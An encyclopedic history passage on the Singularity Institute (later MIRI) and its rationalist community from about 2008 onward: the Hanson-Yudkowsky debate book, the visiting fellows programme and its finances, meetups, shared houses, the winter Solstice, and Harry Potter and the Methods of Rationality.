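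After five years of public argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, MIRI published the whole dispute as a book in 2013. It has more than 700 pages, including about 60 for the Jane Street transcript, and a summary by Kaj Sotala comes after page 500. The book was no use to people who disliked long essays, but it suited academics who wanted the argument in one place, such as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), he counted both men among the most original and important thinkers of the time and regretted that mainstream discussion almost entirely ignored them.

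### Podcasts, introductory sites and public questions

Podcasts mostly reached people who already liked related subjects. *The Future and You* was for enthusiasts of future technology, and *October 28, 2009 Episode* (2009) introduced Yudkowsky by describing his papers for the Institute, his two chapters in a book edited by Nick Bostrom, and his talent for explaining technical subjects in ordinary language. *Rationally Speaking*, which Pigliucci and Julia Galef launched in 2010, was for sceptics. Galef later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. Muehlhauser came from a third such audience. Before he joined the Institute, he wrote a blog about atheism and hosted the podcast *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*, where he interviewed philosophers and, eventually, Yudkowsky.

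Muehlhauser also wrote introductory material, which had been missing. As a visiting fellow in 2011, he published a website about the intelligence explosion for academics, followed by *Facing the Singularity*, a series of short online chapters for general readers. People who had just watched a debate could start with these, which were much shorter than the Sequences.

Yudkowsky also answered questions from LessWrong readers in recorded videos. Readers had to post one question per comment so that others could vote on each. In the surrounding discussion, a commenter objected that he had neither set out his key arguments in a standard form for AI researchers nor asked them why they disagreed. From 2011, Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic who signed as XiXiDu, sent AI researchers a list of questions about when they expected human-level AI and how dangerous it might be, and posted the answers on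 LessWrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was among those who replied. The community learned from Kruel's interviews what experts thought, and researchers who might never have opened a LessWrong post encountered the Institute's questions.

Muehlhauser took questions on Reddit in 2012, after the video session in which Kruel had asked him about Terence Tao. In the video, unlike in the Bloggingheads dialogues, Muehlhauser repeatedly told viewers what to do next. He gave out his email address at least four times, asked for people who could turn existing ideas into papers, and said that the world needed heroes, meaning mathematicians and computer scientists. He told viewers who doubted that they were good enough to write anyway and "let us be the ones who say 'No.'" He had collected the questions on LessWrong, and the people most likely to hear this appeal were already reading the site.

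## Visiting fellows and research associates, 2008 to 2012

Two years before Muehlhauser used the line about letting the Institute say no, Anna Salamon, one of the Institute's researchers, had used it to invite volunteers to live in a house near San Francisco and work on existential risk. In her December 2009 invitation, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) wrote that several brilliant, capable people had never contacted the Institute (SIAI) because they doubted they were good enough. She wanted people with such doubts to write too, because she could assess an extra application at a glance, while losing an applicant could matter a great deal. Ten years earlier, strangers who wanted to join Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list first had to show him why he should want them.

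### From summer interns to a rolling programme

The Institute took its first summer interns in 2008, according to *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings. At least two people who were there that summer returned in 2009, and one of them wrote that the ideas discussed there still shaped their thinking.

The next group came through LessWrong, which banned discussion of AI until the end of April 2009. The site made an exception for *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* because students would soon be making summer plans. The Institute was not yet sure that it would run a summer project and wanted to see who might be interested. It promised special consideration to promising young people but mostly hoped for older people who had already succeeded at something. One reader replied that an earlier attempt to volunteer for Yudkowsky had ended badly, and that the Institute's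 short-term goals had never been clear.

Fifteen LessWrong readers spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, working on projects to reduce existential risk. In December, Salamon announced that the Institute would now take people year-round. Tom McCabe, who was in Yale's mathematics department and had co-written a paper with her that year, forwarded the announcement to SL4 the same day.

By the summer of 2010, fellows were staying for between a week and three months. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, the last call for that summer, also said that fellows would help at the Singularity Summit in August. In the autumn, the Institute prepared to move the programme to a larger house in Berkeley. Jasen Murray, who ran it by then, told GiveWell in early 2011 that it would end in its current form at the end of March. In *Rationality Boot Camp*, he announced that the Institute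 would try something different that summer, and two rationality camps replaced the programme.

### Getting in

Salamon required only three things of applicants in December 2009: the ability to get things done, a serious wish to be rational, and a passion for reducing existential risk. Her much longer list of optional qualities included brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, management experience, a legal background, web design, extraversion, and skills the Institute had not yet realised it needed. She also wanted people who differed from the typical LessWrong reader in ways that might help them notice what others missed. Applicants emailed her to explain their interest and give some evidence of their skills.

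The encouragement had some effect. Under the summer 2010 call, several readers commented that they had sent an email, and others voted these comments up. One voter explained that people online tend to voice disagreement but not agreement, which makes a group look less willing than it is. Another reader, who had taught high-school students, questioned the Institute's interest in winners of mathematics competitions. In this teacher's experience, many of them only tackled problems they were confident they could solve.

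A commenter on the December call raised a more basic objection, asking why the Institute was recruiting from a "predominantly amateur talent pool" instead of Google, Intel or IBM if it wanted to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that building the AI was his part of the problem, and that such companies were "not nearly high-end enough" to recruit from. He wanted a very small group of exceptional people, such as winners of the mathematics and programming olympiads. He took no part in running the fellows programme. While he was still looking for the few people who might solve the central problem, Salamon was looking for anyone useful.

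The terms also limited who could come. The Institute covered room, food and, if necessary, the flight, but Salamon offered no other stipend. One reader wrote that a month without pay would be hard to manage. Another was very interested but would not have enough free time for another year and a half. Students and people between jobs could accept much more easily than the established professionals the Institute had said it mostly wanted.

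### In the house

Kaj Sotala, who later wrote the summary for the book of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, arrived in early April 2010 and kept an online diary as xuenay. In *Travel diary, days 38-47*, Sotala interviewed Mike Blume, who had come for the previous summer and stayed on. About ten people usually ate together at night, and Blume enjoyed the food and the conversation "at all hours". When he first arrived, the house had one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive. Blume got his driving licence at 24 so he could help.

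Fellows could do more or less what they wanted. In her 2009 call, Salamon listed possible projects: research on decision theory, academic papers on subjects such as how fast AI might improve itself, plans for a popular book, and repairs to the LessWrong wiki. She also needed people to edit and publicise The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors entered probabilities for future events and saw what followed from them. Sotala had some trouble adapting to so much freedom but came to prefer it. In 2010 the house introduced a points system, which let fellows choose projects but indicated which ones were likely to be most valuable. In its strategic plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute resolved to give visiting fellows a proper orientation, evidently because it thought newcomers still needed more guidance.

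Some of the most useful work, such as keeping Yudkowsky company while he wrote, was not on any list. He was finding it hard to write his book on rationality without the constant feedback he had got as a blogger, so he came to the house to see whether he would write more with people watching. He then asked Sotala to keep him company at home, and on the first day they tried this, Yudkowsky wrote more words of the book than on any previous day.

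Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, compared the house to a university. Blume agreed, and thought its main purpose was to make people more capable, more rational and more aware of how hard the problem was. By this standard, a fellow who learned a lot and then went home could still count as a success. Blume described the Institute's strategies as ways of delegating the problem. Yudkowsky hoped to delegate it to an AI smarter than people, while the fellows programme would help create a community that might think of new solutions.

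### What the programme cost

In early 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell asked Vassar for a meeting, and Vassar sent him to Murray. Karnofsky's notes of the conversation are the main record of what the programme cost, though the figures come from Murray, who ran it. The programme was costing about $15,000 a month, a rate of $180,000 a year, which was more than a third of the Institute's total spending. Murray described it as mostly a way to bring interesting people to the Institute for a few months and said it had "almost paid for itself" in donations.

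Karnofsky's notes give two conflicting accounts of who was paid. He first wrote that Murray and all the fellows received room, board and $1,500 a month. Two sentences later, he wrote that only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk received the money, and the others got just room and board. Murray and a colleague checked the notes before publication and corrected other points, but both versions remained. The second is more plausible because it agrees with Salamon's calls, which promised no stipend. It also fits the budget better, since three payments of $1,500 would have left $10,500 of the $15,000 a month for rent, food and other costs, while ten would have used up the whole amount.

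Murray's statement about donations is harder to check. Apart from Peter Thiel's gift, the Institute had taken in between $250,000 and $450,000 over the previous year. If the programme cost $180,000 that year and nearly recovered this in donations, about 40 to 70 percent of the non-Thiel money would have come through the fellows. This is possible if one or two fellows were rich or knew someone who was, or if the programme had been cheaper in its earlier months. Murray gave no breakdown, and nobody could have known how many of those donors would have given anyway.

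A fellowship could lead to donations, though. By the time of the interview, Blume was looking for a job as a software developer because he thought a steady salary would cover food and housing for two or three full-time interns. After two weeks in the house, another visitor planned to succeed in a field unrelated to AI and donate some of the money to reducing existential risk. The programme could also attract money from people who had never seen the house. The reviewer of the tax filings became interested in supporting the Institute after reading about the fellows and the camp that followed them. The reviewer promised to pay for one person to attend a camp, and decided after the review to give more.

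*SIAI* pointed out that the Institute's reserves could not have covered a year of normal spending if donations had stopped. In 2009, the year the programme began, the Institute reported the theft of $118,803, enough to pay for nearly eight months of fellows at the 2011 rate. The reviewer suggested moving to "a cheaper part of the planet".

### Glowing reports and unfinished papers

Most people who wrote about their stay loved it. Salamon said that working with this group had felt like learning to think. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of holiday there in 2009. The developer had worried about not being talented enough, and described the others as "the smartest and most dedicated people" they had ever met. Another member of the 2009 group came away understanding what was going on in the field rather than guessing. The two-week visitor compared the stay to a long LessWrong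 meetup and valued being "in the network" afterwards.

Nearly all of these people wrote under the Institute's own calls for applicants, where someone who had been bored or unhappy had little reason to comment. A less flattering account appeared in August 2011 in the discussion of *help fund lukeprog at siai*, an appeal for money to hire Muehlhauser. A former fellow recalled leaving with the feeling that the stay would be life-changing, but "most of the effects faded away within some months", though the fellow remained somewhat happier in the long run. The fellow found the rationality exercises, which the Institute only began to develop near the end of this stay, entertaining but probably not very useful. By the fellow's account, the real help came from living among people committed to thinking clearly, and it stopped when the fellow went home.

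Papers are a firmer measure than feelings. The review of the tax filings reproduced the Institute's list of papers and talks by its fellows in 2009, which has nine entries. Four are talks by Salamon, Yudkowsky and the Institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. Carl Shulman, a long-time volunteer whom the Institute later hired, wrote or co-wrote three of the five papers. Visitors did contribute, but much of the list came from a few people who were already deeply involved.

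In 2010 the Institute tried to organise the work better through the Singularity Research Challenge, a fundraising drive with a list of projects for donors to support. Salamon told prospective fellows to look at the same list for possible projects. Donors mostly ignored the list and gave to the general fund, and only two papers received dedicated funding.

The following year a LessWrong reader asked what had become of the papers. One of the Institute's regular authors replied that there had been a "substantial planning fallacy": the Institute had greatly overestimated how easily it could get skilled people to make progress on them, through the fellows programme and otherwise. Its plan for reporting on the projects had also "failed badly". The Institute had given a paper on charitable funding for AI risk to an outside author who never delivered it, and the next author had not finished it either.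 A comparison of brain emulation with other routes to AI was late but had been sent to a journal. Studies of whether human goals are coherent and of economic growth with software minds had reached conferences in 2010.

Some of the delays were not the fellows' fault. The organisers of one conference accepted a paper on containing a superintelligent AI and then cancelled the event, and a journal cancelled a special issue, leaving the publication of two papers from before the Challenge uncertain. But the programme was also badly suited to academic writing. Under the 2010 terms, fellows stayed for at most three months, less than even a quick journal's delay. A newcomer who spent the first weeks learning the subject would usually have to leave the paper to somebody else, and the Institute had very few people to take it over. At the start of 2011, the fellows were still working on many different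 topics. They were trying to model friendliness formally, revising a decision theory that had come out of LessWrong discussions, looking into ways to increase human intelligence, and asking what the absence of visible alien civilisations implies about humanity's chances of reaching the stars.

### Where four of them went

Blume's path to the house began with a webcomic his roommate recommended. It mentioned Reddit, where he found links to Yudkowsky's essays. He was still a Christian, but he had stopped thinking about the arguments against his faith because atheism scared him. The essays persuaded him that he was fooling himself. He began to write for LessWrong and met Salamon at a meetup in Santa Barbara, where he was a doctoral student in particle physics. The next day she talked to him about existential risk, arguing that with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance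 of changing the outcome was like saving millions of people for certain. He asked for a leave of absence, moved north and never went back to the doctorate.

The Institute had recruited Blume, a physicist, but he did not become a researcher there. He helped with the mathematics of an economics paper and concluded that other people were much more productive at writing papers than he was. He looked after the computers, set up a private copy of LessWrong for discussing projects, and then looked for a job so that he could support others. Whether this was a good use of his training depends on how well he would have done in physics and how much the interns he hoped to house would achieve.

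The Institute must have hoped that some visiting fellows would become staff researchers, as Peter de Blanc did. In 2009, as a visiting fellow, he wrote a mathematical paper on whether expected utility, the quantity a rational agent is supposed to maximise, is well defined for a very general kind of AI. By February 2011 he was a research fellow on the staff and had submitted a paper to a conference on general AI. Sotala took longer, continuing to write papers with the Institute after the 2010 visit and becoming a research fellow in late 2012.

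Muehlhauser rose much faster than any of them. In March 2011, as an outsider, he argued in detail on LessWrong that the Institute should publish in mainstream journals. In April he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work with its staff, and he soon posted a list of reasons for the Institute not to publish in them. He may simply have learned facts that outsiders did not know, such as how long revisions took. But he changed his mind soon after joining the people he had been criticising, so their company may have influenced him. The former fellow whose gains had faded also thought that being around the others had mattered more than the lessons.

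The appeal for money to hire Muehlhauser began on 24 August 2011, during a wider drive that had raised $31,000 of its $125,000 target. Donors could write "Yay for Luke!" on their cheques. At about the same time, Murray resigned to start a business, and the Institute hired Muehlhauser as a researcher and Louie Helm as director of development. Helm had taken over some of Blume's computer work in 2010 and, as a volunteer, had persuaded Muehlhauser to apply. Muehlhauser became executive director in November, within nine months of first contacting the Institute. When a LessWrong reader asked whether it would look bad for the Institute to be run by a recent intern, Muehlhauser replied that it did not expect people to "pay [their] dues". He also admitted that the research team had suffered when he left it to become director.

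He is the fellowships' best success story, but the rolling programme had officially ended in March, shortly before he moved. He spent much of his fellowship helping to run the first rationality camp and writing the strategic plan. His case also suggests that encouragement in a public call was not always enough. For more than a year before he applied, the Institute had been telling hesitant people to write to it, but Helm still had to phone him.

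### Research associates

Between the summers of 2010 and 2011, while visitors were still staying at the house, the Institute started a research associates programme as a cheaper way to get research done. Associates lived wherever they liked and kept their own jobs or studies. The Institute asked them for work relevant to Friendly AI and might pay their travel when they presented it at conferences. A reader of *the singularity institute is expanding its research program* asked whether this was enough for associates to do research full time. The reply was that it was not. The Institute could not afford to fund full-time research, but it could get some extra research "with almost no increase in our funding levels".

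Visiting fellows could arrive with little more than ability and enthusiasm, learn by talking to the staff, and discover, for example, that they were better at computers than at economics. Research associates worked without a house full of colleagues, so they were useful only if they already knew enough to choose a problem and write about it alone. They could also stay with a paper through a year of revisions, which hardly any visiting fellow could do. Dewey, one of the associates, wrote a chapter for an academic book out of the Challenge project on containing a superintelligent AI.

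MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that its research fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than in all previous years combined. It thanked eight people, all staff members except Daniel Dewey, Joshua Fox and Sotala, whom the Institute had not yet hired. An earlier count listed eight publications for 2012 and five for 2000 to 2011. Staff alone had four in each period, so the increase came from the associates, though academic delays later pushed many of the papers into 2013.

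Muehlhauser still believed that people worked faster together. Work on decision theory was progressing well through blog posts, a workshop and a mailing list, but with the money, he would have brought the smartest people into one building and let them work on nothing else. In the meantime, the Institute could afford the associates. When it launched its website under its new name, MIRI, in 2013, it described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. It listed the associates on its team page and still accepted applications for visiting fellowships.

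## Local meetups, shared houses and the move to the San Francisco Bay Area, 2009 to 2014

Muehlhauser could not afford to bring everyone into one building, but by 2012 the Institute's readers had begun to gather on their own, first in local groups and later, in some cases, in shared houses near its offices. They paid for this themselves, so it cost the Institute very little.

### How the groups spread

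The first meetups usually formed around somebody well known. In *Bay area OB/LW meetup, today, Sunday, March 29, at 5pm*, Salamon (2009) told readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong that Yudkowsky and Vassar would be there and that another guest would lead some rationality games. Yudkowsky commented afterward that he had got home at 4:08 a.m. and that the evening had been "epic". Another reader asked for tips on holding a meetup. Robin Hanson called the first New York meetup for 24 April 2009, when he was in the city for a conference on prediction markets. About 15 people came, and one of them handed out business cards and started a mailing list.

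Readers elsewhere had to organise meetups themselves. In *Starting a LW meet-up is easy*, online by early 2011, a volunteer offered to talk with anyone thinking of starting a group. Organisers announced their events in the site's discussion section, and Salamon linked to all of them in a prominent post every Friday, under a plan described in *Upcoming meetups*. The site's developers then added a form for announcing meetups and a sidebar list of "nearby" ones. A reader commented on *Upcoming meet-ups*, the post that introduced the list, that Melbourne and Seattle are not near Waco, Texas. Another commenter thought that only New York and California had more than one regular group.

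The Institute counted local chapters in more than 20 places in August 2011. In November 2012, *Weekly LW Meetups* (2012) listed 16 places with regular meetups, five of them outside the United States, and mailing lists for 12 more areas with irregular meetups. Groups in Tel Aviv, Saint Petersburg and Mumbai followed in 2013. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by one of LessWrong's most popular writers, later took up the practice, and *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022) lists times and places for 205 cities.

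A city on such a list might have very few members. In Marin County, north of San Francisco, about six people had dinner at a member's house on Tuesdays, according to *Weekly Marin CA meetup*. In *Doodle*, Green-Lowe (2011) set a minimum of six people for meetups in San Francisco because, in his experience, everyone had far more fun at that size. He let members vote on activities such as bowling and ice skating. In Durham, North Carolina, members discussed Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story a few chapters at a time.

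These groups needed almost no money, but most needed one person who would keep organising. Columbus, Ohio, had a series of workshops in the summer of 2013 and a long weekend for visitors that October. In January 2014 its organiser, Daenerys, announced a move to Portland, Oregon, and asked to meet the people there.

### New York

Jasen Murray, who later ran the visiting fellows programme, got the New York group going in 2009 by promising to be at a fixed place twice a month for at least two hours, whether or not anyone else came. When he left for California in April 2010, his successor made the meetups weekly, moved most of them from a diner to a private home, and temporarily banned discussion of general AI and Friendly AI. Instead, members set themselves weekly goals, admitted to the group when they had missed them, and asked one another for advice on anything from programming languages to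 dating profiles. They greeted each other with hugs. The group had been almost all male, but more women began to come in the autumn of 2010. In March 2011 the new organiser wrote that he had not known life could be so much fun.

This was a strange way to recruit for work on AI risk. Nearly all the new members came through friends in the group rather than through LessWrong, and for a while they could not discuss the Institute's main subject at meetups. But the group did teach Yudkowsky's ideas. Less Wrong NYC advertised a public lecture on the Sequences for 5 February 2011, in a classroom on the Bowery, beginning with the essays on evidence and belief. That summer, as one of the hosts explained in *New York Less Wrong*, the group added Saturday meetups for people busy on weekdays and planned monthly parties.

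Friendship kept the group together long enough for its interests to change. LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018) reports that the group still met every Tuesday, and that its topics included decision theory and how to build an AI that people can safely interrupt. Some members had also become organisers in the Bay Area. Besides Murray, Julia Galef had moved from New York to Berkeley by July 2012 to work on the new Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

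### The winter Solstice

The New York group is best known for creating a holiday. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who wrote on LessWrong as Raemon, loved his family's Christmas Eve but did not believe the words of the carols. He wanted equally beautiful songs about things he did believe. In December 2011, about 20 members met for dinner and a ritual he had designed. They began in a room lit by candles, lasers and lava lamps, singing joke carols about horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's monsters. As the evening went on, they turned off the lights one by one, sang darker songs and read shortened essays from the Sequences. They read the last essay by a single candle, put it out, and then sang about a better future.

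Arnold wanted the ritual to mark the danger of AI, among other things. He told LessWrong readers that a badly designed AI could wreck the world more thoroughly than nature ever had. He also said he did not want followers "blindly reciting the faith", and asked anyone who thought the ritual dangerous to tell him. One reader found most of it harmless, but thought that reading aloud from Lovecraft and the Sequences resembled a cult's use of scripture. A lay leader of a Unitarian congregation suggested inviting people who were almost rationalists, because a ritual could attract new people.

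The next year 50 people squeezed into Winterfell, a three-storey house that Arnold had taken with four friends. *Ritual Report* describes a gathering of about 20 a week later at Citadel, a house in Boston. The holiday's website, Secular Solstice, gives the 2013 attendance as 150. In *State of the Solstice 2014* (2014), Arnold counted 180 people in New York and about 130 in the Bay Area, and estimated that roughly half of each audience came from outside the rationalist community. He noticed that these outsiders mostly did not mind the material about technology and defeating death. The people most uncomfortable with it already knew the ideas and either disliked them or worried about what their friends would think. One of them compared it to introducing a partner to your parents, whose quirks embarrass you more than they bother your partner. Arnold's feedback was informal, but it suggests that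 members sometimes worried more than they needed to about frightening people off.

A LessWrong group that started in Leipzig in December 2013 held a much smaller Solstice a year later. By then it shared essays, songs and exercises with the distant communities on both American coasts. Thirteen people spent three days together, cooking, singing some of the American songs and doing a CFAR exercise for getting to know one another quickly. The main celebration lasted from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning and ended in a pillow fort. Almost everyone read something, led a song or a game, or made food, and one participant thought this intimacy mattered more than the length of the event.

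Arnold had hoped that the Solstice would become a mainstream holiday for atheists and sceptics, but it has mostly remained a rationalist one. Royster reported in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that nearly 500 people attended the Berkeley event in December 2025, including researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and MIRI. Arnold hosted it, and he now helps to run LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley.

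### What drew people to the Bay Area

The Institute had moved to the Bay Area in February 2005 to be closer to its donors and potential team members, according to LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*. GiveWell finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. That year, the first international summit on effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, took place at a house in Oakland where the staff of the start-up Leverage Research lived and worked, according to *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025). *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* attributes the area's importance to founder effects, meaning that later arrivals went where the early organisations were. Technology jobs made the move affordable. Gordon Worley, the SL4 veteran who wrote *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, worked at a start-up during the week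 and went to rationalist parties at weekends.

The local meetups grew quickly but were less friendly than New York's. In March 2011 Lucas Sloan wrote in *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community* that his monthly Berkeley meetup had grown from 7 people to about 40 in eight months, and that he had enjoyed the first one more. A guest who tried to talk to everybody during a four-hour meetup would get about six minutes with each person, and people who met only once a month could easily forget one another. Sloan had heard visitors rave about New York, and he copied its weekly schedule. He would host Wednesdays at a Berkeley Starbucks, while Shannon Friedman and Divia Melwani would host Thursdays at Tortuga, a planned community in Mountain View that Patri Friedman had founded.

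People in shared houses met every day, rather than only at meetups. A typical house had three to five rationalists in their twenties or early thirties, who had private bedrooms and shared a kitchen and living room. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article prompted by later allegations about groups in this scene, counts the visiting fellows' house on Benton Street as the first such house. It also says that Yudkowsky has always kept his distance from this kind of community building.

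By the summer of 2012 Shannon Friedman was sharing a house in Berkeley with several other people, and she offered her spare room to visiting rationalist women. *Berkeley visit report*, by Evelyn, who ran the LessWrong group in Fort Collins, Colorado, describes her four days there with a friend. Peter de Blanc gave up his studio so she had somewhere to sleep, and the organiser of the Berkeley meetup, a doctoral student in mathematics, shared his groceries. She met Yudkowsky, Galef and Aubrey de Grey, and Muehlhauser made time to discuss her friend's work in finance. On the Saturday they all went to a housewarming at Asgard, the new San Francisco home of Will and Divia Eden (evidently the Divia who had co-hosted the Thursdays at Tortuga), where about half the guests were women.

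For more than four years, LessWrong's weekly lists of meetups around the world linked to Evelyn's glowing report about Berkeley, so someone looking for a group in Ohio or Brussels could come across it.

### For and against living in one place

Evelyn's visit illustrates much of the case for concentration. She could find out whether she liked these people without giving up a job or signing a lease, and she went home with a writing partner and a new friend whom she kept working with online. According to *Should you visit an EA hub*, Peter McIntyre tried a longer stay, spending a month at Event Horizon, a San Francisco house for rationalists and effective altruists, and walking to an internship at CFAR each morning. People who stayed could find housemates, colleagues and partners in the same crowd. A meetup organiser quoted on LessWrong called moving there one of the best things a person could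 do about existential risk, because the jobs and hundreds of possible collaborators were there.

In CFAR's 2017 impact report, having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors that a workshop participant's expected impact had increased. But people willing to move across the country for a cause have usually already decided to do more for it, so the move may be a sign of the change rather than its cause.

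Critics worried first that the move would weaken the communities people left. The evidence is mixed. New York lost Murray and Galef but still had the larger Solstice in 2014, even counting only community members, who made up half of each audience. A former organiser in Austin stayed for years because the city was cheap and had technology jobs, and left only when MIRI hired him. He reported that his successor ran the meetup better than he had and that it was growing. A smaller group, or one with nobody ready to take over, would have been at greater risk.

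The Bay Area was also expensive. In 2017 a house with three bedrooms and one bathroom on Ward Street in Berkeley, where several rationalist houses had clustered, cost $4,100 a month, or nearly $1,370 a room. High rents encouraged people to share houses, and social life moved into them. *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* explains that newcomers struggled because so much happened in private houses, where residents invited people they already knew. Its writer was a member who had tried to fix this. The complaint went back at least to 2014, when a visitor to that year's Solstice commented on *State of the Solstice 2014*. The visitor found everyone welcoming but met several people who were deeply depressed, and others who had moved there for a community that "doesn't really exist yet". Sloan had described a milder version of the problem three years earlier, when he kept seeing the same people at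 meetups but was friends with few of them.

Bendini, a British rationalist, made the fullest attack in a 2017 post-mortem on *The Craft and the Community*, the last part of the Sequences. He wrote that enthusiastic people moved to Berkeley, went quiet online, and seemed different six months later. One reader suggested they were just busy seeing their friends. The former Austin organiser, now in Berkeley, objected that the charge was too vague for him to tell whether it had happened to him. Another reader was about to move into Onward, one of three Bay Area group houses with children. She expected her housemates to help with child care, so her husband could work full time and she could work part time without paying for day care.

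Another commenter accepted part of the criticism. A person whose employers, landlords and closest friends are the same few people can lose their job, home and friends in one quarrel. The commenter lived in the Bay Area but relied on a job for intellectual growth, on family for personal growth, and on a large city for everything else, which seemed much safer than trusting any one community.

Bendini's alternative was a new community in Manchester. The owner of its shared house later wrote in the comments that people had moved out without warning, owing the owner about £3,000 in rent and bills. The amounts were disputed, and the owner thought the community was doomed.

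## Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality, 2010 to 2026

The Harry Potter story that the Durham group discussed reached far more people than any meetup. Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, usually called HPMOR, on FanFiction.Net, a free archive of amateur stories about other writers' characters. He posted the first chapter on 28 February 2010 and the last on 14 March 2015. The story has 122 chapters and over 660,000 words, and covers only Harry's first year at Hogwarts, a school of magic.

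In J. K. Rowling's novels, the orphaned Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who treat him badly. In Yudkowsky's version, his aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry learns science at home. He arrives at Hogwarts in the habit of testing what people tell him, and he runs experiments on magic with Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy. The results make Draco doubt that wizards from non-magical families are inferior. Harry also befriends Professor Quirrell, who thinks much as he does, and takes nearly the whole year to discover that Quirrell is the murderer Voldemort.

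Yudkowsky gave different reasons for writing *Methods of Rationality*. Two months in, he told readers that he had started partly to prove that he could still write thousands of words a day on something easier than his book on rationality. He later told the journalist David Whelan that the plot came to him because he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. By the end he was describing the story as recruitment. In *Author's Note 119*, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that it would be hard to explain briefly why fan fiction was a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad contestants. The early note is better evidence of why he began, since he wrote it before he could know how many people would read the story.

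At first the story took little time from Yudkowsky's other work. He wrote 365,000 words, more than half the total, in nine months. The rest took more than four years. He blamed himself for the slowdown, saying he had read too many reviews, promised chapters by fixed dates, tried to live up to readers' praise, and planted many clues that he then had to resolve. In late 2012 the Institute let him work on the story full time for a week so that he could finish two chapters.

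### A lesson in a shop

In the sixth chapter, Harry wants to buy an emergency healing kit while shopping for school supplies with Professor McGonagall. She suspects him of planning something dangerous. He replies that he is only preparing for things to go worse than he expects, because people's plans are nearly always too optimistic.

As evidence, Harry describes an experiment in which researchers asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish their homework. Yudkowsky has him report that only 13%, 19% and 45% of the students finished by those dates.

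Harry then explains the cause. Researchers asked one group how long a job would take if everything went as well as possible, and another how long it would take if everything went normally. The two groups gave practically the same answers. People apparently picture each step going to plan and leave out delays they cannot foresee. Harry's remedy is to ask how long similar jobs took before. When the job is new, he tries to be so pessimistic that things turn out better than he expected about as often as they turn out worse. He gets his kit, and much later he uses it in a failed attempt to save Hermione's life.

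Psychologists call this error the planning fallacy, and Yudkowsky named the chapter after it. He had described the same experiment, with the same percentages, in a 2007 essay that became part of the Sequences. Unlike the essay, the story can teach readers about the fallacy even if they have no prior interest in errors of judgement and only wonder whether an eleven-year-old can win an argument with a teacher.

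### From the story to LessWrong

Yudkowsky published the story under the pen name "Less Wrong", so everyone who opened it on FanFiction.Net saw the blog's name. He also named many chapters after ideas he had written about there. The first printed volume includes "Positive Bias" and "The Planning Fallacy", and the second includes "Belief in Belief" and "Hold Off on Proposing Solutions". All four match, or nearly match, the titles of essays in the Sequences. A reader who searched for one of them could easily end up on LessWrong.

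The plot gave readers another reason to visit LessWrong. Yudkowsky told them they could solve its mysteries from clues in the text, and members compared theories between chapters. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 12* (2012) opened that March, just after the previous thread passed 1,000 comments. Near the end of the story, Yudkowsky left Harry surrounded by Voldemort and his followers and asked readers to find a way out. He reminded them that Harry had sixty seconds but they had hours, and that they should hold off on proposing solutions. Readers sent him an enormous number of answers.

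In his author's notes, Yudkowsky asked readers for donations as well as theories. From February 2012 he published the notes on a separate website, hpmor.com. According to Fanlore's wiki page about the story, he used the site to promote the Singularity Institute, CFAR and nutritionally complete muffins. That December he advertised CFAR's four-day workshops, which required no knowledge of LessWrong, and asked readers to donate to CFAR's first fundraising drive. He said he would work on HPMOR full time until he finished it if they gave a total of $1 million, and the Singularity Institute, which paid his salary, had agreed to this.

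Even an announcement of a publication date could show readers how to state uncertainty. In *Author's Note Ch. 97*, from August 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that he was 75% confident the chapter would appear at 7 p.m. Pacific time on the 14th. In March 2015, as the story neared its end, he told readers that MIRI needed a new executive and competent mathematicians. In the same note he asked for a Hugo nomination and for an introduction to Rowling, hoping to publish the book for charity.

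### Artificial intelligence in the story

Someone could read all 122 chapters without learning that Yudkowsky worried about AI, because the subject comes up mostly in hints. In the healing-kit scene, Harry says that a job people expect to finish in two months can take over thirty-five years. This is probably a joke about AI research, whose founders planned a two-month study for the summer of 1956, thirty-five years before the story's 1991 setting.

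A clearer hint comes later, in the inscription on the magic mirror that hides the Philosopher's Stone. Read backwards, it says that the mirror shows the viewer's "coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky had introduced this phrase in 2004 for the goal he would give a Friendly AI, which was roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

Other parts of the plot resemble the Institute's concerns. Prophecies foretell that Harry will endanger the world, so Voldemort forces him to swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it. The Institute likewise wanted to fix the goals of a powerful mind while people could still control it. The Interdict of Merlin prevents wizards from writing down their most powerful spells. Muehlhauser proposed a similar limit in his 2011 video, saying that a future textbook of Friendly AI should not explain how to build dangerous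 systems, just as nobody should publish instructions for making a deadly virus.

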